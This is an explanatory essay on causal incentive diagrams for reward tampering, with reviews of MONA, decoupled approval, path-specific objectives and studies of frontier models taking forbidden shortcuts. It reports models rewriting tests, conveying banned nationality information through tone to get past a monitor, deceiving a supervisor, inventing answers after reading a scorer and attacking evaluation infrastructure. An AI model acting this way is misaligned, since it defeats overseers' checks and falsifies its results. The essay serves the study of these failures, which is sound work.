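His example has an agent that must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request, unless it first makes a detour to press a button that disables such requests. Suppose that reaching the target earns a reward of 10, the detour reduces the reward by 1, and a request arrives half the time. Going straight earns 10 if the agent refuses requests and an average of 5 if it accepts them, while the detour earns 9 either way. An agent that can't refuse will therefore press the button. Under the new reward, with δ = 0.1, the agent earns 10.1 by going straight and accepting requests, 10 by going straight and refusing them, and at most 9.1 by taking the detour. The scheme relies on refusal not reducing the reward and on every other way of blocking updates reducing it at least somewhat.

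A more basic criticism applies when the reward function represents a person's preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives for systems that can influence what people want. One is an "initial reward" objective, for which they cite the reward-tampering paper. It judges the whole future by the person's preferences at the start. They show that this objective can still give the system a reason to influence the person's preferences.

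In one example, Bob has become a conspiracy theorist and wants the system to show him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest, the system will draw him back in, because it still optimizes for his earlier preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A TI-considering agent would also have an incentive to keep Bob's preferences from changing. A TI-ignoring agent wouldn't try to stop him from changing his mind, and would switch to his new preferences if he did.

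In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, and an assistant that maximizes his initial reward encourages him to become one. Once he does, he hates it. The change in his preferences doesn't increase the assistant's reward and is a side effect of getting him to write poetry. Carroll and colleagues still count this as an incentive to influence, which by their definition exists whenever every optimal policy makes preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An ICI requires the effect on reward to pass through the changed preferences, so maximizing initial reward can remove the ICI without protecting Derek from this influence.

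People's preferences also fit poorly with the assumption that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent it trains. A program that computes reward on a separate computer might meet this assumption, but Bob's preferences affect what he reads, says and does, whatever the agent does next. This restores a path from the reward function to later states, and so to the reward, even for an agent that judges those states by its current reward function and ignores later changes to it.

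## Is a control incentive on the reward process necessary or sufficient for tampering?

Once a diagram marks some variables as the reward process, tampering could be defined as an agent acting on an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on one of those variables. This fits the original coding example, where the agent has an ICI on the scoring script M if it can edit the script, but not if the script is write-protected.

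Small changes to the example show that a control incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for tampering. The modified examples are derived here from the definition published by Carey and colleagues, not taken from the literature. That version of the definition requires a difference in expected utility for only one alternative decision.

### A script that the agent can only break

Suppose the tests are strong and editing the script can only break it, making it return 0 for every program. Fixing the fault earns 0.8, hard-coding the answers earns 0.3, and doing nothing or editing the script earns 0. The only optimal policy is to fix the fault and leave the script alone. If only the script changed, to the state that editing would have produced, the reward would fall from 0.8 to 0, so M has an ICI.

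If the script were write-protected instead, every option would earn the same reward as before and the agent would behave the same way, yet M would have no ICI. The incentive comes entirely from a harmful option that the agent doesn't take.

The ICI arises because the definition counts losses as well as gains. One fix is to require an instrumental goal instead, since altering this script never raises the reward. Another is to compare the agent's choice only with doing nothing. The script stays intact in either case, so the ICI disappears, but only because someone chose a suitable comparison.

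An agent can also influence the reward process in desirable ways, such as by protecting its reward function from accidents or asking its user for clearer feedback. The diagram admits an ICI in these cases too, along the same paths that would let the agent avoid correction or force answers out of the user.

### A tie between editing and fixing

For the opposite failure, suppose an edited script again returns 1 for any program, but a repaired program also scores 1 on the intact script. The other options earn less, so editing the script and repairing the program are now both optimal.

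If an agent edits the script, its reward depends on the script, because restoring only the script would reduce that reward to 0. If an agent fixes the fault, its reward doesn't depend on the script, because its program scores 1 whether the script is intact or altered. An ICI must be present under every optimal policy, so M has none. An agent that edits the script therefore tampers without an ICI on it.

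The program S has no ICI either, since an agent that edits the script doesn't depend on S. But S and M together do have one under the extension to sets of variables in Carey's thesis. If both took the values they would have had if the agent had done nothing, the reward would fall to 0 for either agent. The incentive analysis can therefore show that the agent needs to change the program or the script, but not which one it will change.

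Ties like this can easily arise when the reward depends only on whether the tests pass. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, models that couldn't get enough reward by solving problems rewrote the tests instead, which brought the same reward with less effort. An exact tie also requires an agent that can do the honest work reliably. If its repairs succeed only nine times in ten, fixing earns 0.9 on average, so editing is the only optimal policy and M has an ICI again.

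A designer can break the tie by penalizing edits. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying reward hacking in models trained on coding tasks, detects edits with a program that compares files before and after the model's work. For one model, increasing the penalty cut the rate of reward hacking on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, from 38 to 15 percent.

In the tied example, a penalty p for an altered script reduces the reward for editing to 1 − p, so fixing becomes the only optimal policy. But M now has an ICI, because the honest agent's reward would fall from 1 to 1 − p if the script alone were altered. The penalty therefore creates the incentive that was supposed to define tampering, even though it removes the agent's reason to tamper.

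### Side effects and intentions

An agent can also damage its reward process without gaining from the damage. Suppose the script is write-protected and the tests are strong, but fixing the fault requires a new version of a shared library. The new version doesn't change the script's scores, but it stops the script from receiving the user's corrections. If the user's ability to correct the script is one of the intended conditions, an agent that installs the new version has tampered under the reward-tampering paper's definition, which doesn't mention motives. But M has no ICI, because restoring it to its earlier state wouldn't change the reward.

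One could reply that tampering has to be deliberate, so that this is only an accident. The user would still have lost control of the script. Carey defines *impact incentives* to cover influence of this kind. A variable W has one, relative to a baseline policy π′, if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(W^{\pi}, W^{\pi'}\right)\right] > c$$

for every optimal policy π. Here $W^{\pi}$ is the value of W under π, δ measures the distance between two values, and c is a positive threshold. A graph with a single decision admits an impact incentive on W if directed paths lead from the decision to W and to a utility node. Unlike an ICI, it doesn't need a path from W to the utility.

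If the baseline is doing nothing, impact incentives give the right answer for the library and for the script that the agent can only break. They still give the wrong answer for the tie, because one of the optimal policies leaves the script alone.

Carey's definition of *intent* does better on the tie because it concerns the policy an agent has chosen, not all the optimal ones. Take a chosen policy π* that earns more than some alternative π′. There are two ways to test whether its influence on a set of variables Z explains the difference:

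$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[U_{Z_{\pi^*}}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U] \quad\text{(additive)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{Z_{\pi'}}\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U] \quad\text{(subtractive)}.$$

The additive test checks whether the worse policy would do as well as the better one if it had the better policy's effect on Z. The subtractive test checks whether the better policy would do as badly as the worse one if that effect were removed. In both tests, Z must contain no unnecessary variables. The additive test is equivalent to an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, and Carey adds the subtractive test.

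In the tied example, the alternative to editing the script is taken to be doing nothing. Altering the script would raise the reward for doing nothing from 0 to 1, and restoring it would lower the reward for editing from 1 to 0. By both tests, the agent that edits the script therefore intends to influence it, while the agent that fixes the fault intends to influence only the program.

The next table compares the three concepts, with inaction as both the baseline and the alternative policy. In the second column, loss of user control counts as tampering.

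| Case | Tampering | ICI on M | Impact incentive on M | Intent to influence M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing is the best option | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Editing can only break the script | no | yes | no | no |
| Editing ties with fixing, agent edits | yes | no | no | yes |
| Editing ties with fixing, agent fixes | no | no | no | no |
| Fixing blocks corrections as a side effect | yes | no | yes | no |

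Intent matches every case except the side effect, which the impact incentive covers. But the results depend on which alternative the agent's behavior is compared with. If the alternative is to break the script, an agent that fixes the fault also counts as intending to influence the script, since it would otherwise have lost its reward. Carey also evaluates intent in a model of the agent's beliefs, so we need to know what the agent believed. For example, an agent that deletes the script because it mistakes it for a temporary file does not intend to influence the script.

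### What the graph leaves out

Even together, these concepts can't identify tampering. Suppose the script contains a faulty test, so that a good repair scores only 0.8. The script is write-protected, but the agent can make the good repair and report the faulty test to the user, who corrects it. The repair then scores 1. Doing both is the agent's best option, so M has an ICI and an impact incentive, and the agent intends to influence it. Few people would call reporting a faulty test tampering.

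Now suppose that the test was sound and the user had good reason to keep it for future programs, but the agent used a false report to persuade the user to drop it. The arrows, the rewards and this program's value to the user, W, can all stay the same. All the incentives are then the same too, although the agent has now deceived the user into changing the script.

To identify reward tampering here, someone has to specify which variables belong to the reward process and which kinds of influence on them are legitimate. The comparison with the true objective that specification gaming required isn't enough, because the difference lies in how the agent persuaded the user.

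*Countdown-Code* uses tasks designed so that a model can earn the proxy reward without the true one only by editing one of two files. Comparing the files is therefore enough to detect tampering. In an ordinary software project, where updating an outdated test may be part of the job, the same check would flag honest work.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call parts of the environment "delicate" if they are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. The reward function can be delicate because a modified function might no longer punish the agent for modifying it. A person's political views can also be delicate because it may be wrong to rank them at all. Farquhar et al. acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is a difficult ethical choice.

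### When the reward depends on people

The graph for the content recommender discussed earlier admits an ICI on the user's opinions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, which would give the system a reason to show posts that provoke strong emotions.

Researchers disagree about whether acting on this incentive would be reward tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say that social media algorithms are tampering with reward if they really do influence users' emotions to get more likes and their intended task is to provide useful content. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that the reward function is just the rule that turns clicks into numbers, and that this rule never changes. In their view, the user is part of the environment, so the system tampers with how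 the environment responds, which they call "user tampering".

The disagreement matters in practice because several of the agent designs against reward tampering assume that the reward function carries no information about how states will change. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that users' hidden preferences do carry such information, because they affect which recommendations succeed, and the system records those successes in its state. They conclude that these designs don't apply to recommenders.

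Their own definition also depends on a label that the designers supply. They mark influence on the record of successful recommendations as desirable and influence on the user's hidden preferences as undesirable. A system "exploits" user tampering if, in some state, it makes a different recommendation than the same learning process would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't affect preferences.

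For the coding agent's script, this test gives the same answers as the intent column of the table. It catches the agent that edits in the tied example, because that agent would have fixed the fault if it couldn't affect the script. But it misses the library and wrongly includes the honest bug report.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea in a simulation with left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. Users who saw posts from the opposing side became more likely to click on posts from their own. One user initially had a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance for the others. Over 30 recommendations, a trained system first inferred this user's leanings, then showed mostly right-wing posts, and finally switched to left-wing posts, which the user was now more likely to click on.

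A simpler policy earned similar rewards without this strategy. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then chose whichever source had done best. Yet repeated training runs produced the polarizing policy. The researchers built the polarization effect into the simulation, so the result is evidence that a learner can find such a strategy, but not that real recommenders do. It also suggests that a very small advantage can determine what a system learns, and an ICI doesn't measure that advantage.

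### Removing the incentive but not the influence

The redesign by Everitt, Carey and colleagues rewards predicted clicks instead of actual ones, and the model that predicts them must exclude any effect of earlier posts. Designers could train it, for instance, on how often people click on posts offered individually. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change for their own reasons. If a user develops an interest in politics, a system that relies on the old model will keep showing them too few posts about it.

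Farquhar and colleagues treat this redesign as one case of a path-specific objective. Let Z be the delicate part of the environment and ā a default action. The agent chooses the action a that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\right],$$

the utility it would get from a if Z developed as it would have under ā. The action can still change Z, but the objective gives no credit for doing so.

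In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns a reward of 1, while a short one earns 10 but is blocked by a person standing beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates its options as if the person stayed where they were, so it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route.

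This removes the incentive to push, but side effects remain. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. It slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. The preferences still drifted because the simulation made users more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

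The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that influence the agent doesn't aim for is unlikely to do harm. An impact measure, which penalizes the agent for moving a variable away from a baseline, addresses side effects directly. But Carey notes that, like the penalty for editing, it creates an ICI on the variable, because the agent has a reason to keep the variable near the baseline. A recommender with such a penalty might try to stop its users from developing new interests.

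### Help for the human judge

Many AI systems learn from people who rate their answers, and those people can make mistakes. A convincing summary may get a good rating even if it leaves out the main points. Scalable oversight is a family of methods for helping people judge work they couldn't evaluate well alone, for example by having a second AI system point out errors.

Better help can reduce the reward for deception, but it can't remove the ICI on the person's judgement, because the answer affects the judgement and the judgement determines the rating. Suppose the help is perfect, so that a correct answer always earns 1 and a deceptive one always earns 0. The system's best policy is then to answer correctly. But if the system answered correctly and the person judged the answer as they would have judged a deceptive one, the rating would fall to 0. The judgement therefore has an ICI, just as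 the breakable script did.

The same is true if the helper is a tool that inspects the system's internal workings. The designer could remove the path only by making the rating independent of what the person thinks of the answer, and the rating would then no longer be human feedback. The important difference is whether the system gets its rating by being right or by misleading the person, but both use the same path.

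A better objective may also fail to settle which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that each one either tends to cause undesirable influence or is too risk-averse. They suggest that the problem of changing preferences may have no straightforward solution.

### Ruling out tampering at design time

Defenders of the incentive approach can reply that critics who use these examples expect too much of it, since Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use diagrams only to rule out instrumental goals. A designer who finds a path through the reward process has a reason to look more closely, and a false alarm wastes only the time spent investigating.

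This answers the case of the breakable script and partly answers the tie. The graphical test is safer than the definition it was designed for. The tied example has no ICI on M, but its graph still contains the path D → M → R, so a designer who checks the graph will notice the danger. The soundness proof by Everitt, Carey and colleagues also covers all policies, not just optimal ones, so without such a path no policy could raise its reward through M.

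Opryshko and colleagues developed a training method based on current-reward optimization. In their experiments, it reached the best possible returns in settings where methods that keep an agent close to a trusted policy often couldn't avoid hacking and still learn the best policy.

But an agent without an incentive to control the reward process may still interfere with it. Suppose the reward comes from a second copy of the script that the agent can't reach. If editing the original neither raises nor lowers the agent's reward, fixing the fault and overwriting the original earns as much as fixing the fault alone, so both are optimal. The user may still need the original to score other programs.

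To exclude this as well, a designer has to prevent the agent from affecting the script or show that any unintended effects will be harmless. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for a reward function that can be isolated. They know of no general way to prove stability, and their simulated users didn't have it.

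## Do trained systems act on the incentives that a diagram shows?

A control incentive describes what an optimal agent has reason to do, but the system a learning algorithm produces may be far from optimal. Only experiments can show whether trained systems act on the incentives in a diagram.

One relevant diagram describes training, where rewards change the system. Another describes the task the system performs afterwards, where it may still be scored but no longer learns from the score. A coding agent might train with a scoring script it can edit and then work with one it can't, or the reverse. Some experiments change the training diagram and examine what the system learns. Others change the later task, or give the same task to systems that were trained differently.

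### Training without a reason to tamper

In 2020, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed *decoupled approval* for agents that can tamper with the feedback they learn from. As Farquhar and colleagues describe it, the agent takes one action but receives feedback on another, drawn separately from the same policy. Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated world where such tampering is possible, and found that it worked in complex 3D environments.

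The coding agent shows why this helps. Suppose it fixes the fault half the time and edits the script half the time. An intact script gives approval of 0.8 for fixing and 0 for editing, while an edited script gives 1 for either action. In ordinary training, editing always earns 1 and fixing earns 0.8, so the agent learns to edit. With decoupled approval, the action taken determines the state of the script, but the approval goes to a separately sampled action. Fixing then earns an average of ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 1 = 0.9, and editing earns ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. Tampering still inflates the feedback, but no longer favours the action that caused it, so the agent learns to fix the fault.

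Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a special case of the path-specific objectives described in the previous section. Those objectives require an estimate of how the delicate part of the environment would have developed by default. The designer can produce this estimate by simulating a trusted policy, writing a rule for how that part normally changes, or holding it at its present value. In the simulated recommender, all three methods slowed the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts and added less than 15 percent to training time.

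The environment still contains the path from the agent's action through the delicate variable to the reward. Farquhar and colleagues explain that the incentive disappears because training optimizes a different diagram that lacks this path. In their ice cream example, an agent that acts at random one time in ten sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident and then takes the short route, which raises its average reward from 1 to 1.43.

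### Algorithms that optimize different diagrams

The learning algorithm can also change which diagram describes what training optimizes. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents that can't always carry out the action they choose, for example because a supervisor interrupts them or a motor is damaged. Several standard training objectives lead to the same optimal behaviour when nothing interferes with the agent's actions, but the paper shows that they lead to different behaviour when something does.

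The algorithms differ in how they value the next state. Q-learning moves its estimate of an action's value towards

$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(S', a'),$$

where R is the reward, γ discounts later rewards, and Q(S′, a′) is the estimated value of taking action a′ in the next state S′. The maximum assumes that the agent will get to take its best next action, so the possibility of an interruption never enters the calculation.

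The Sarsa algorithm estimates values using a single next action instead of the maximum value over all next actions. "Virtual" Sarsa draws that action from the agent's policy, and "empirical" Sarsa uses the action that actually occurred. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that collect the most reward, without estimating values in this way.

Langlois and Everitt compared the four in a small environment where an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but gets the opposite of its choice 10 percent of the time. In either task, it can do the work or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward in the simulation is 0 for doing the work and 1 for exploiting the flaw, while in the real task it is 2 and 3. When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the simulation, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent gets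 a reward of −3.

The table shows what each algorithm learned in all 100 training runs. The average rewards follow from the payoffs, without discounting. The last two columns come from other environments. In one, the agent can disable its off switch before a supervisor uses it. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves are then random.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In real task | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
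|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | real | exploits | exploits | −2.6 | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | real | exploits | exploits | −2.6 | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | exploits | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | real | works | exploits | 2.7 | yes | no |

Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in the simulation so that it can exploit the real task. An agent that did honest work in both would have averaged 1.8. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa behaved as if their chosen actions always took effect, and in the diagram for that problem, the agent has no incentive to defeat the supervisor. The supervisor caught these agents whenever they entered the real task, which reduced their reward but exposed the flaw to the designer. They also drank the whisky because they ignored interference with their actions. Empirical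 Sarsa accounts for interference with later actions but not with the current one, so it avoided the real task without learning to deceive the supervisor.

All four agents faced the same environment and the same rewards. A diagram of the environment alone would therefore have given the right prediction for evolution strategies and the wrong one for Q-learning. The results are also limited to small problems in which the algorithms had time to settle on a policy. Empirical Sarsa's objective doesn't always have a solution, and when it doesn't, the algorithm has no policy to settle on.

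### Shortening the horizon

MONA changes the training diagram on purpose. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it, so it can reinforce an early step that sets up a later reward hack. MONA credits an action only with

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look promising to the overseer.

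The theorem in *MONA* compares the diagrams for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. With ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from the current action through all later states to all later rewards, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on each of those states and rewards. With MONA, the diagram admits an ICI only on the next state, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent may still have reason to mislead the overseer about its current step, but it has no reason to prepare a hack for later.

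The researchers tested this in three environments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not how thorough they were. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

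In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the right answer always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70 percent of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

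Ordinary training pushed the score well above 0.4, while MONA reached roughly 0.4. The monitor found almost nothing to penalize in the ordinarily trained model, which had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while MONA's barely moved. This intervention tests whether a trained policy responds to a variable, which a diagram alone can't establish.

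The third environment was a gridworld with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, but a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to deliver one box. It can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both in. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from data that the original researchers released:

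| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Delivers one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA might have prevented the hack merely by keeping the agent from discovering it. To test this, the researchers started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA removed the behaviour and taught the agent to deliver a single box. In the programming environment, models tried the hack under both MONA and ordinary training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. These results are good evidence that MONA prevented the hack by changing the agent's incentive.

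### What MONA gives up

MONA earns less measured reward almost by definition. In the loan environment, it earned about 0.4 out of a possible 1, although the extra reward came only from using nationality. The loss matters more when a long plan is good but the overseer can't see why. *MONA* gives the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert players first thought it was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant, so an overseer who shared their first judgment wouldn't have approved it.

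MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the future reward that the expert would expect to earn after the agent's action. It can therefore do better than imitating the expert, though ordinary reinforcement learning will usually earn more reward. The researchers intended MONA for systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate. They advised against using it for the systems of the time, whose reward hacks developers could still detect and correct.

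Good approval is also hard to supply. The approval in the gridworld came from a policy that already performed the task as intended. Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples, which scored an action by its predicted chance of leading to intended behaviour minus its predicted chance of leading to a hack. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but completed the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original work, and attributes the failures to too little training. The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that mostly fails at the task may not have learned enough to hack it either.

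### When approval depends on outcomes

The hack returned when the researchers changed how they calculated approval in the loan environment. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the tone influenced the frozen model.

This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the agent's own later states and rewards. The diagram shows approval as a single node, but here that node contained a path from the summary, through the frozen model's decision, to its reward. The agent therefore had an incentive to influence the frozen copy's decision, though it no longer had one to influence its own later decision.

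According to another of the paper's theorems, MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval equals the future reward under that policy. The theorem is meant to show that MONA can be competitive. But if the measured reward is flawed, the policy that maximizes it may be the hack, and approval that perfectly predicted that reward would then teach MONA to hack as well. MONA's safety depends on an overseer who approves steps because they seem sensible, not because they raise the measured reward.

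MONA also does not prevent hacks within a single step. In the programming environment, the model could still read the tests at the second step and hard-code the expected answers.

In two less successful experiments from the same project, systems failed to act on an incentive that was present. In one, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the summary earned reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinarily trained model still didn't mention it and continued to convey it through tone. The researchers think the model was already unlikely to mention nationality before training began, so it seldom produced summaries that did.

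In the other, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in half of them. When rewarded for the whole series, both would have gained by letting the bidder with the higher limit win for a penny. The agents tried various ways to coordinate, including signalling their limits through their opening bids. But they settled on bidding up to their limits, just as they did under MONA, where no reward carried over between auctions. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training several agents over long episodes. An optimal policy would have collected the reward in both cases, but a learning algorithm has to find the rewarded behaviour and reinforce it often enough to learn it.

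### Useful and useless shortcuts

Experimenters can also leave training alone and change the incentive in the task. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models on seven jobs on a simulated computer. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service was about to run out of credits. The model could scale the service down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. Each job had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent.

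Two versions allowed the shortcut, but it helped to complete the job in only one of them. The models took the shortcut in about 8 percent of runs when it helped and about 0.5 percent when it didn't. Because both versions gave permission, the difference is evidence that the shortcut's usefulness affects whether the models take it. In a diagram, making the shortcut useless removes the path from it to the completed job.

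Another pair of versions forbade the shortcut. The models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure was available, and in 37 when the researchers blocked that procedure. If a model's only goal were to complete the job, the first version would resemble the tied coding example, in which an agent could edit the script or fix the fault for the same reward. Neither route would be necessary, so the other team's credits would have no ICI. Blocking the official procedure would leave only the shortcut, so the credits would then have an ICI.

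The increase therefore fits the incentive analysis, but the models still didn't take the shortcut in 173 of the 210 runs. In some of these runs, the model may have lacked the skill to get around the block. In others, it chose not to finish the job. When they were 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the job incomplete. A diagram with completion as the utility fits GLM-5.1's choice much better than GPT-5.5's.

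The models took the forbidden shortcut just as often when they were told that success was critical. In a small follow-up with two Gemini models, adding an official way to report the obstacle cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4. This fits the finding that the available options matter more than pressure in the prompt. But a reminder of the policy also cut shortcuts to 4, although it changed neither the options nor their effects on the job.

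Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues record what each model did and don't claim to know its motives. They say that usefulness explains part of the behaviour, but they don't rule out other causes.

### The same opportunity for every model

In these experiments, Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

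Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found similar variation after planting shortcuts in text-based games. A model could find a hidden file with the solution, exploit a bug in the game's code, or read or rewrite an opponent's instructions. The software recorded these hacks automatically, so the results didn't depend on a judge's opinion. But it counted opening the solution file as a hack even if the model didn't use the solution. Averaged over the four shortcuts, hacking rates for twelve models ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

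A model's rate of using one shortcut was a poor predictor of its rate of using another. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs less often than any other model, at 8 percent, but rewrote its opponent's instructions most often, at 31.4 percent. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent of trials, and five models never did.

In three puzzles, most of the models hacked more often as the researchers made the puzzle harder. This makes sense if a shortcut becomes more attractive as honest success becomes less likely. An ICI is either present or absent, so it wouldn't reflect this change. Threatening to replace a model if it lost had little effect overall, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked less. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced but didn't eliminate them.

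The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden string of characters without breaking set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least sometimes. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates over 475 runs per model included 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI used another AI model to detect the attempts and regards the rates as lower bounds.

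In the most striking attempt, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. AISI had misconfigured the test, so the model could succeed only by cheating, as in the jobs with a blocked procedure.

AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that training methods have a substantial influence. Models also differed widely in how they cheated. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

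The rates aren't comparable between studies, which count different behaviours as cheating. Within each study, though, every model had the same opportunities and the same test of success. If the diagram's utility is success on that test, the same diagram applies to every model, so it can't explain why one cheats many times as often as another. The diagram shows what a system that pursued only success would have an incentive to do. Evidence of how closely a given model resembles such a system has to come from its training or behaviour.

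### Incentives in training, behaviour in the task

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of training on deployed behaviour. They found the highest rates of specification gaming in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models, but such comparisons can reflect any difference between the companies. They therefore also compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Both models faced the same settings and scoring, so the task gave them the same incentives.

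In all four pairs, the model with extra training gamed its specification more often. The relative increase ranged from 32 to 170 percent across the pairs. It averaged 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Mathematics and programming problems were a large part of the extra training, so the models may have learned to game similar tasks because doing so earned reward.

The comparison can't establish that explanation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the increase came from rewarded exploits and how much from the style of reasoning that such training encourages. The further training also made the models more capable, and some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to game them. To test the incentive itself, one would have to train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with exploitable rewards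 and one without, and then give both the same new task. The *MONA* experiments controlled the training incentive this way but mostly tested the models on the kind of task they had trained on.

One of the eight settings shows why the score in a deployed task can't simply stand in for the utility. A model had to complete several short tasks and save its answers, but the file that should have contained an article to summarize was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary. This looks like an agent maximizing its score.

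The researchers then told the models to skip any task they couldn't do. The rate of invented answers fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7 percent. The scoring program they had described to the models checked for an answer to every task, so a system optimized only to pass would still have had an incentive to invent answers.

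## Why do incentive criteria give no account of goal misgeneralization?

A trained system may ignore an incentive because training never found the best policy, but goal misgeneralization can happen even when training succeeds completely. The agent that followed the anti-expert had learned to visit the spheres in the right order, usually at its first attempt. It failed only later, in a situation its training had not included.

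### Two optimal policies

Both incentives that Everitt, Carey and colleagues define depend on a condition that every optimal policy must meet, such as responding to X. An incentive is therefore a property of the model, and we can write $\mathcal{I}(M)$ for the incentives in model M.

Suppose that $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are both optimal in the training model $M_{\text{train}}$, but only $\pi_1$ does what the designer wants in a new situation $M_{\text{test}}$. The incentives $\mathcal{I}(M_{\text{train}})$ are the same for both policies, so any criterion that depends only on those incentives must classify both policies the same way, and will be wrong about one of them.

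Computing the incentives in the new situation doesn't help, because $\mathcal{I}(M_{\text{test}})$ is also the same for both policies. It describes policies that are optimal there, and $\pi_2$ isn't one of them. Comparing the two models can show that misgeneralization is possible, because some policy optimal in training would do badly in the new situation, but it can't show whether training produced that policy or a better one.

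Assuming that the agent is optimal only in training doesn't determine how it behaves elsewhere. If we assume that it is also optimal in the new situation and that the reward is correct, we have already ruled out misgeneralization.

### A coin at the end of the level

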